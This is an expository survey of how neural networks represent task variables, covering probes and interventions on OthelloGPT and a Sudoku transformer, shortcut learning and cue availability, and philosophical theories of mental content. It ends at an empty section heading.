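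If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression, the usual fitting procedure, won't even find that rule. The colour is uncorrelated with *m* and with *p*, so both get a weight of zero. This fits the results from the real probes, which did little better than guessing the colour.

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons to calculate the colour *c* from *m* and *p*. One outputs *m + p* when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with *−m − p*. Adding their outputs and subtracting 1 gives *c*. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned something similar. If so, OthelloGPT encoded *m* and *p*, and the probes calculated the colour from them.

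On black's turns, *p* is always +1, so the labels *c* and *m* are identical. Nanda fitted linear probes to only the odd-numbered moves or only the even-numbered ones. The probes were nearly perfect on those moves, and they worked reasonably well on the other moves once he reversed their output. A researcher who had looked only at black's turns could have concluded from a nearly perfect probe that OthelloGPT represents black and white, but the same probe would have got most of the colours wrong on white's turns.

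### Changing the board inside the network

Nanda and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT uses the new directions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They compared, in 1,000 test cases, the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. The linear intervention reduced this to 0.10, about as low as the 0.12 from the more complicated nonlinear method. When they erased a disc instead, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

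This is better evidence for the relative encoding than the probe accuracies are, because a single "mine" vector for each square has the right effect whichever colour is to move. A vector that made a disc black would make it the player's own disc on black's turns but the opponent's on white's.

This encoding is useful because a move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. If the labels are mine and yours, the same neurons can check legality for both players. With black and white, the network would need separate checks for the two players or an extra step to combine the colour with the turn. A drawback of the relative encoding is that every disc that isn't flipped changes its label when the turn passes. But a transformer doesn't have to update a stored board, because it can recompute the board at each position from the list of moves. Both Nanda and colleagues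 and Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, that draw only on the current player's earlier moves or only on the opponent's.

A probe can read information that does not affect the network's moves. Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, which worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probe accuracy was about as high there as anywhere. They also trained a single-layer network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but changing the encoded board did not change the moves in the expected way.

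### Forced passes and white's turns

The labels "mine" and "yours" could also depend on either of two variables, the player to move or whether the move number is odd or even. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so a network could track the player to move just by counting. After a forced pass, counting gives the wrong player, because the same colour moves twice in a row and white plays the odd-numbered moves from then on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the move list does not mark passes.

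Nanda and colleagues labelled positions by move number, so their accuracies can't show whether OthelloGPT tracks whose turn it is or how many moves have been played. Cao and colleagues replayed every game to determine whose turn it was, and their linear probe was also about 99.4% accurate. An average over all positions doesn't settle the question either, because the two labelling methods agree on every position before a pass.

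The network's predictions after a pass would be a better test, because a network that relied on counting would predict moves for the wrong player. It is harder to track whose turn it is than to count, since the network must work out that the other player has no legal move.

The same issue arises in chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on 16 million human games. The interpretable directions typically described the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned". To avoid complications from this, the researchers recorded activations only immediately before white's moves. Their linear probes for the piece on each square had an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But on white's turns, "white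 knight" and "my knight" mean the same thing, so this score is not evidence of which viewpoint the network uses.

Chess would be a good place to test the difference, because its rules are less symmetrical than Othello's. White's pawns move up the board and black's move down, so a network can't find the legal moves just from knowing which pieces are "mine" and which are "yours".

### A board or a collection of local rules

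One objection is that OthelloGPT may use many local rules that usually give the right answer, without representing the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an example from earlier work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one early neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a good guess, but it can be wrong because the player may have chosen A4 to trap discs in another direction.

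Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one later layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an *R²* above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points where that pattern was present, and by 3.1 points where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore have some effect of their own, but other mechanisms also contribute.

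OthelloGPT sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues decoded both from every layer and found that this pattern began around move 30 and became more frequent towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Even at this stage, changing the network's representation of the board changed its moves and reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

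These findings are evidence against the view that the network always computes the board exactly and always uses it before anything else to predict moves. They are compatible with a network in which some local rules fill in a representation of the board and other local rules use it. The main question is whether both sets of rules share the same representation. The interventions suggest that they do, because changing one disc in the representation changes the whole set of predicted moves as the game's rules require.

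Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, provide further evidence of a common record. An ordinary linear probe for the board has 192 directions, three for each square, and they need not have anything in common. Lee and colleagues fitted a more constrained probe, which scores each possible content *c* of a square *s* as

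*score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c*.

Here *rₛ* is a vector for the square, *f_c* is a vector for mine, yours or empty, and *B* is a matrix that depends linearly on the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters. Two dimensions were enough for the contents of a square, one for empty or occupied and one for mine or yours. Squares with similar vectors also tended to be close together on the board, and this tendency was much weaker when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. The 192 directions therefore look like parts of one system. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes with these vectors.

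In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the layout of the board from retrained models without using probes, with an accuracy of up to 99%. Their result covers where the squares are, but not whose discs are on them.

Illegal moves provide another test, because OthelloGPT never saw any in training. Cao and colleagues replaced single moves with illegal ones and fitted linear probes to the activations at those moves. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe sorted moves into four classes with 78% accuracy: legal moves, moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The activations must therefore contain some information about what each player could do, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it.

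They also compared pairs of legal moves by the same player from the same position, where one move captured a particular disc and the other did not. The probe's reading of that disc differed greatly between the two, as it should if the network applies the rule for captures. The network's rules are still imperfect, as 885 of the 1,000 complete games OthelloGPT generated were legal throughout.

Whether a network represents the board consistently may also depend on the games it learns from. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which a version trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Championship games cover a narrower range of positions than random ones, so rules that work only in those positions may have been good enough in training.

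### Two games in one network

If networks keep what their task requires, changing the task should change what they keep. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of two games with the same board but different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many move sequences are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different board positions, so it is often impossible to tell from the moves which game is being played.

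Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for both games. Directions fitted to one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as the other game's own directions, so the network used largely the same code for both. It had a separate signal for which game was more likely. Chawla and colleagues changed this signal in ambiguous games and looked at the moves that were legal in only one of the two variants. Standard Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48 before the change, 0.68 when they pushed the signal one way and 0.01 when they pushed it the other.

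Another variant removes trapped discs from the board instead of turning them over. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both, a probe recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. The network had largely discarded the variant's board, which was consistent with the moves but almost never useful. A perfect predictor would also ignore that board, because such a sequence almost certainly comes from standard Othello, so the result fits the theory of belief states equally well.

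### Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid in which every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. People usually picture the state of a puzzle as the contents of its cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it went on to solve 97.5% of new ones. They fitted linear probes to its activations just after it had received a puzzle's starting digits:

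| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit could go in a cell, if the cell is empty | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a row, column or box already contains a digit | 243 | 100% |

The perfect scores for possible digits follow from the perfect scores for rows, columns and boxes. For a given cell and digit, let *r*, *k* and *b* be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 if not. The digit can go in the cell only when *r + k + b* = 0, and a linear probe can check this by testing whether the sum is below one half. The probes' directions matched this explanation. For the same digit, the directions for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.65 (1 means identical) when the cells shared a row and a box, about 0.33 when they shared only a row, and close to 0 when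 they shared no row, column or box.

The same facts do not determine the contents of the cells. If a digit is in a cell's row, column and box, it may be in that cell or in other cells. Even all 243 facts together can leave the contents undetermined. Suppose that the top row has a 1 in the first column and a 2 in the fourth, and that the second row has a 2 and a 1 in those columns. Swapping the two digits in both rows changes four cells, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits. The swap also doesn't change where the remaining digits can go, so a solver that tracks which cells are full does not need to store which of the two arrangements is on the board.

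Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses the row, column and box directions. In 300 puzzles, they found the cell and digit that the network was about to fill in. They replaced three components of its activations with their values from the following step, so that the digit appeared to be already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

That figure is weak evidence on its own, since any large enough disturbance would change the top prediction. Patching the earliest layers also changed it in 95% to 99% of cases, before the row, column and box code had formed. The drop in the original prediction's score is more informative, because it was largest in the middle layers, where the code appears. When those layers were patched, the new top prediction was still legal on the original board about three quarters of the time, so the patch had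 not simply broken the network. Removing single attention heads gave more specific results. Without a head that specialised in the bottom three rows, the network gave higher scores to digits that those rows already contained, but not to illegal digits in other rows.

These results do not establish that the network lacks the contents of the cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow report only linear probes for them, and the Othello case shows that a linear probe can fail to find information the network does encode. The probes also read the activations at only one position, but the starting digits remain in the input, and later layers can retrieve information from earlier positions.

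### A different variable or the same facts

In Othello, a disc's colour *c*, its mine-or-yours label *m* and the player to move *p* are related by *c = m·p* and *m = c·p*. Knowing whose turn it is lets you convert either labelling into the other, so both express the same facts. In Sudoku, many grids share the same row, column and box facts, so you cannot recover the grid from those facts alone. The Sudoku code therefore represents a different variable from the contents of the cells.

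Nanda and colleagues argue that the choice of coordinates can depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One person could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance. But Newton's formula for gravity uses the squared distance, so the next step can use the activation as it is. This is an observer-independent reason to prefer the second description. The same reasoning favours the mine/yours labelling in Othello. No linear map turns *m* and *p* into *c*, so the two labellings are not interchangeable for a layer that reads its input through weighted sums. They are also not equivalent under the identifiability theorems, which allow only linear changes of coordinates.

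The weakness of this view is that it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one. Nanda and colleagues call the mine-and-yours encoding sensible "in hindsight". A researcher who tries different labels until a probe is almost perfect can usually think of a reason the task needs the label that worked. The Othello case had one real prediction. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was working from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Olah was right about the form but did not specify the variable. Sudoku is a somewhat better test, because its rules single out rows, columns and boxes before anyone examines a network.

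OthelloGPT also encodes which discs have just been flipped. Nanda and colleagues found directions for these flips that a linear probe could read with an F1 score of up to 0.97, and changing the directions affected the predicted moves. The current board already reflects the flips, so a list of what the next move requires would probably have left them out. The information a network needs depends on the procedure it has learned as well as on its task, and researchers often discover that procedure only by studying the network.

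## The view that networks keep the cue that is easiest to extract

In many tasks, several variables predict the right answer, and some take much less computation to extract than others. One view is that training selects the variables that are easiest to extract. Suppose someone is sorting library books into fiction and non-fiction, and most novels, but few other books, have a red sticker on the spine. Looking for the sticker is much quicker than reading a page, and avoiding the few mistakes may never seem worth the extra effort.

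On this view, a network keeps the easiest cue because training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A small change in the weights is enough to use a cue that already varies strongly in the activations, whereas the network first needs neurons that compute a cue if it depends on a complicated combination of inputs. Once the network has removed most of the error by using the easy cue, little error is left to drive the learning of the harder one.

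### From simplicity to availability

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their examples include networks that detect grass instead of cows, and a metal token instead of pneumonia. They compare this with the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, which explains why speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". How easy a cue is to learn depends on the network's architecture and training data, just as how easy a word is to say depends on the speaker's anatomy and earlier languages as well as the word's length.

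The idea also draws on research into simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when several fit the data. This bias is often useful. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to label strings of bits by whether a hidden set of about half the bits contained an odd number of ones. Although they could have memorised the examples, networks trained on only about an eighth of the possible 16-bit strings learned the rule and labelled new strings perfectly. The bias is harmful when the simplest function that fits the data is not the intended one.

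Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. Paren lists several definitions, including a decision boundary with few straight pieces, a function that a small network can learn, and a function with a short description. A function that is simple by one definition is often simple by the others, but it need not be.

Networks can also favor an easy cue over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 32-bit strings with an easy cue in the first half and a harder one in the second. A single linear layer could read the easy cue, while the harder one required the network to detect when exactly one of two conditions held. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time, but in some cases a less reliable easy cue still suppressed it.

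### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data in which they could vary the two independently.

Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two latent variables, the shortcut *z_s* and the core variable *z_c*. Given the label, the two variables follow a Gaussian distribution with means *yμ_s* and *yμ_c*, variances of 1 and covariance *σ*. The predictivity of a variable is the probability that its sign matches the label:

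*ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)*,

where *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.85 requires a mean of 1.036, and a predictivity of 0.90 requires a mean of 1.282.

The network does not receive *z_s* and *z_c* directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c*,

where *w_s* and *w_c* are random directions of length 1. The factors *α_s* and *α_c* are the amplifications. A larger amplification is like repeating a cue in many places or giving it a wider range of values. The second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a variable through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The network then has to undo those layers to recover the variable. Neither change affects predictivity.

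To see which variable a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z_s* and *z_c*. If *ŷ* is the network's answer, coded as +1 or −1, their measure amounts to

*reliance = |mean of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |mean of ŷ·sign(z_c)|*.

Shortcut reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core variable, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

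This subtraction is necessary because an optimal classifier may also use the shortcut. With the predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 and the covariance of 0.6 used in the experiments, the optimal classifier classifies by the sign of 0.27*z_s* + 0.66*z_c*. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core variable alone, so the shortcut adds little when the core variable is available.

### Which cue the networks used

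The main experiments used 3,200 examples to train networks with eight layers of ReLU neurons. When both variables had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they favoured it even when it was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues then found that the bias grew as they added layers to the network, when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core variable's amplification. When the two variables were equally predictive but differed 32-fold in amplification, networks with nonlinear neurons had a larger bias than linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification, as the networks favoured variables nested behind fewer nonlinear layers.

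A 64-fold difference in amplification is extreme, but in a test with images, a much smaller difference was enough to bias a network. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded *z_s* and *z_c*. The circle's area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When the two shapes were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which often cover more of a picture than the object does.

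### The first gradient step

A linear model shows where the advantage comes from. Let its output be *f(x) = v·x*, let all the weights *v* start at zero, and let the loss be ½(*y − f(x)*)². The first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of the average of *yx*. Since the average of *yz* is *μ* for each variable, a step of size *η* gives

*v = η(α_s μ_s w_s + α_c μ_c w_c)*.

Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the output after this step is approximately

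*f(x) ≈ η(α_s² μ_s z_s + α_c² μ_c z_c)*.

The amplification is squared because it counts twice. It makes the gradient larger, and then it multiplies the variable again when the new weights act on the input. A fourfold amplification of the shortcut has this effect:

| | Shortcut | Core variable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Class mean *μ* | 1.036 | 1.282 |
| Amplification *α* | 4 | 1 |
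| Contribution after one step, *α²μ* | 16.6 | 1.28 |
| Contribution at the end of training | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The first two contributions are in units of *η*, so only their ratio matters. The shortcut's contribution is about 13 times as large as the core variable's, although the core variable is the better predictor. If training stopped here, the model would be right about 86% of the time, little better than if it used the shortcut alone.

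The last row of the table, which assumes a covariance of 0.6, shows that a linear model eventually stops relying too heavily on the shortcut. The model's output is *f = c_s z_s + c_c z_c*, where *c_s* and *c_c* are the contributions of the shortcut and core variables. If training continues in small steps, each contribution changes at a rate proportional to *α²* times the average of (*y − f*)*z*. Because *α²* is 16 times as large for the shortcut, *c_s* first rises towards 0.50, the best value for a model that ignores the core variable. But the remaining errors are correlated with *z_c*, so *c_c* keeps growing. As it does, the shortcut becomes less useful and *c_s* falls. The contributions stop changing only when *c_s* is 0.15 and *c_c* is 0.37, whatever the amplifications are.

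Amplification therefore affects how long a linear model takes to reach the best solution, but not the solution itself. With a 64-fold difference in amplification, the same error changes the model's use of the core variable 4,096 times less than its use of the shortcut, so the model may still depend on the shortcut if training stops early.

The correction also depends on the cues sometimes being wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses linear models in which each cue is right or wrong independently of the others. If every cue is sometimes wrong, logistic regression gives each a contribution of log(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the cue's predictivity. This is 1.73 for a predictivity of 0.85 and 2.20 for 0.90, so the core variable counts for more regardless of amplification. If the cues are always right in training, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary farthest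 from the nearest training examples. Contributions are then proportional to squared amplification, so a shortcut with four times the core variable's amplification counts 16 times as much. Further training does not change this, because the cues are aliased and nothing in the training data can correct the initial preference.

### Why a nonlinear network may not correct itself

A linear model can reduce its remaining errors only by finding a better weighted sum, which eventually requires the core variable. A nonlinear network can also memorise the exceptions. Paren trained networks on 8,000 strings with five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and one harder cue that was always right. The networks fitted about 99.9% of the training examples, but in most settings they struggled to use the perfect cue when it was ten or more bits long. With no other cues, both types of network had learned a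 16-bit rule from the same number of examples. The easy cues and memorisation apparently left too little error for the networks to learn the perfect cue.

Hermann and colleagues give a more formal account based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel, *k(x, x′)*, measures how much a small training step on the example *x′* changes the network's output for *x*. In very wide networks it barely changes during training, so researchers can analyse it before training. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. The error in each pattern shrinks as *exp(−ηλt)*, where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the pattern's eigenvalue and *t* is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

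Hermann and colleagues calculated how the function that a two-layer network learns responds to a small change in the amplification of either variable. A linear network is equally sensitive to both. For a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

*α_s² μ_s² − α_c² μ_c²*.

The network is therefore more sensitive to the shortcut whenever *α_s μ_s* is greater than *α_c μ_c*. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core variable's is 0.90, the shortcut's amplification needs to be only 24% higher than the core variable's.

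This result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, which suggests that the effect is subtle. The calculation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their experiments are better evidence for practical networks than the theorem is.

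Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption that examples lie close together. In their model the data form clusters. The shortcut matches the label in a few large clusters and conflicts with it in some small ones. A linear network learns the directions of the large clusters faster because they have larger eigenvalues. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster *k* after training has the size

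*|w_k| = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)*,

where *π_k* is the cluster's share of the data, *m_k* is the distance of its centre from the origin, and *V* is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that *m_k* is 1 for a cluster with 47.5% of the data and for another with 2.5%. If *V* is 0.1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If *V* is 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96. The larger cluster dominates the trained network only when the data within clusters are spread out.

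This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two results use different standards. Hermann and colleagues compare a network with the optimal classifier for the training distribution. The formula from Lim and colleagues describes the best linear fit to that distribution, and that fit may depend heavily on the shortcut. A linear network can therefore fail when the data change, even if it relies on the shortcut no more than the training data justify.

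Lim and colleagues also show that the problem can arise without the max-margin solution. They analysed a penalty on large outputs, which prevents a network from maximising its margin. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one from training with squared error, which still favours the larger clusters.

### Can availability be measured before training?

The explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a cue is available is that networks use it. To predict which cue a network will use, researchers need a measure of availability that they can set before training. In artificial data the experimenter chooses the amplification, but for photographs no such value is known in advance.

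The number of pixels a cue covers doesn't fully determine how easily a network extracts it. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image. All images in a class received the same colour at the same position, chosen so that the change would be large and consistent across the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 15.56% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training and 10% by chance. When Wu and colleagues applied the pixel changes to other images, the network predicted the pixel's class 72% of the time. This shows that a network can rely on a tiny cue instead of the whole object if the cue is consistent enough. It doesn't show that a network will choose a less predictive cue, because the pixel predicted the label perfectly.

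Hermann and Lampinen found a more promising measure of how easy a cue is to extract, which is how accurately a linear probe can recover it from an untrained network. Probes recovered colour most accurately, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features were equally predictive, trained networks preferred the one that probes had recovered more accurately. The order held in two architectures, but it probably depends on how the researchers drew the shapes and textures, since networks trained on photographs often favour texture over shape.

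Lim and colleagues propose a measure based on the kernel. For a list of labels *g* and the kernel matrix *K* of the training examples, availability is

*A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)*,

where *‖K‖* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *K*. The value is high when the labels vary along patterns with large eigenvalues. In images of digits with a patch in the corner, availability increased with the size of the patch. On two sets of photographs, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by examining what trained networks predicted.

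The availability measure also failed in one test. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to distinguish two kinds of birds, one much more common than the other. The network first learned the shortcut of always giving the more common answer. Its final predictions were closer to the label based on the background than to the correct label, even though the background label had lower availability.

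Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. Lim and colleagues used photographs in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A network trained from scratch depended on a label that combined animal and colour, while one pretrained on a large collection of photographs that included cats and dogs depended more on the animal. Pretraining does not always help. When Wu and colleagues took a network that could already classify the normal images and trained it further on the images with the altered pixels, it still adopted the shortcut, possibly because the pixels always matched the label, whereas some of the cats and dogs did not fit the colour rule.

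Sensitivity is one measure of how simple a function is, and it doesn't depend on any network. For a function on strings of bits, it is the expected number of single-bit changes that would alter the output, so simpler functions have lower sensitivity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with random bit errors. For many randomly chosen rules, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on strings with errors but did not learn the rule that applies to strings without them. Peters and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards functions with low sensitivity. But the best function for strings with errors is usually less sensitive than the true rule, so some of the failure comes from the data.

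Paren found that transformers handled unreliable cues better than simpler networks did, but handled long cues worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference. A preference for the easier cue can disappear with enough data. When there were just two cues and at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network learned to use the better cue in every case.

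The way training proceeds can also change which cue a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on digits whose colour was a shortcut. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, although the noise contained no information about the label. Smaller training batches reduced the bias. A measure taken before training would not capture either effect.

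### When shortcuts compete

Shortcuts can compete with each other, which a model with only one shortcut and one core variable leaves out. In Alavi's linear model, each cue has a fixed strength, and the model adds the strengths of cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. Suppose the core variable has strength 2, shortcut A has strength 3 and shortcut B has strength 2. If only A is misleading, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the model is right. If retraining removes the model's reliance on B, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. But when both shortcuts are misleading, removing B raises the total from −3 to −1. Removing a shortcut therefore improves the worst case but can cause new errors on inputs where that shortcut had been helping.

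Alavi found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish cats from dogs. Each image had four artificial marks, such as a coloured border, and each mark matched the label 95% of the time. The network correctly classified 99.2% of test images from the same source but none of those with the worst combination of marks. Randomising all four marks in training raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%. When Alavi randomised only some of the marks, randomising one more reduced accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on images where that mark matched the label and another mark, which was not randomised, did not.

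Competition among shortcuts also makes them harder to detect. With eight such marks, changing one rarely altered the network's answer because the others together had more influence. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the network's output scores revealed all eight.

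## The view that training leaves a feature's meaning open

A network can rely on an easy cue and still be right on every training example if the cue and the core variable always agree. According to the view that training leaves a feature's meaning open, such training doesn't settle whether the network's internal signal represents the cue or the core variable. Similarly, a toddler who hears "doggy" only when the family's spaniel is in the room may never misuse the word at home, but to the toddler the word could mean this dog, spaniels, dogs or pets.

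Philosophers have worked on a general version of this problem since the late 1970s, mostly using examples about animals. They ask what gives an internal state its content, meaning the outside condition it stands for. Anyone who says that a direction in a network represents shape rather than a correlate of shape relies on some answer to that question.

### The frog and the pellet

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described how a frog's visual system responds to small dark objects moving across its view. The frog shoots its tongue at them. In the wild these objects are often flies, but an air gun pellet can set off the same response.

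The frog's internal signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". When a pellet sets it off, the signal is false under either of the first two meanings but true under the third, in which case the frog is just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how the philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem harder. He supposed that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at either is then equally useful, so natural selection seems unable to favour one description over the other. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a state counts as adaptive only under a description that makes it the solution to some problem. Biologists who study animal foraging, for example, rely on such descriptions.

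Fodor also raised a more general difficulty, the disjunction problem, for the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a state that dogs usually cause but that a fox in poor light can also cause. Because both animals cause the state, the theory implies that it means "dog or fox" and that the fox causes no error. We would like to say instead that the state means "dog" and that the fox has caused an error. The same problem can arise for any mistake, since the theory can count the cause of the mistake as part of the state's content.

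An obvious fix is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the fox, but not the pattern of light on the retina, which also causes the state whenever a dog does. It also doesn't explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog in good light".

### Selection, learning and use

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises Fred Dretske's early theory, in which learning determines what a state represents. The state represents the condition it carries information about at the end of the learning period. It carries that information if, in suitable background circumstances, the condition has a probability of 1 given the state. If the state represents something other than foxes, a fox that sets it off after the learning period causes an error.

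Dretske later held that a state's content depends on what it has the function of indicating, and found a difficult case in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and therefore down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be the content instead. This requirement seems to rule out innate perception, which is a serious problem.

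Ruth Millikan determines what a signal means by looking at the system that uses it. In the frog, this is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The mechanism spread through past generations because it provided food, and it could provide food in the usual way only when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food". Critics object that success also required the food to be free of infection and no hungry crow to be nearby, so the theory seems to include these conditions in the signal's meaning. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about them.

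Karen Neander instead starts from what causes the signal. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if the animal has it, and the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On her theory, the signal means roughly "small dark moving thing". The signal can still be wrong, since a frog with certain brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is not small.

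Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan and Neander differ. The kimu are imaginary animals with a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory their brain state means that there are fewer predators this way, whereas on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski points out that a kimu would eagerly follow a red flag into a crowd of predators. In machine learning terms, red is a proxy for safety and the flag is a distribution shift.

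Nicholas Shea's theory determines what a signal represents from both its correlations and how later processing uses it. The theory starts from a task function, which is an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilised by evolution, by learning from feedback or by contributing to the organism's survival, or have been intended by a designer. The signal represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs the task. For the frog, Shea chooses "nutritious flying object" over "little black thing", because an explanation in terms of little black things also has to include the fact that they tend to be nutritious.

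Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that all these correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits each of them. She argues that theorists prefer the explanation with fewer steps for their own convenience. Shea holds that explanatory relations are objective. That may be right, but it doesn't fully answer Egan's objection, because she accepts that the correlations are objective and denies only that one of them is privileged.

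### The theories applied to one network

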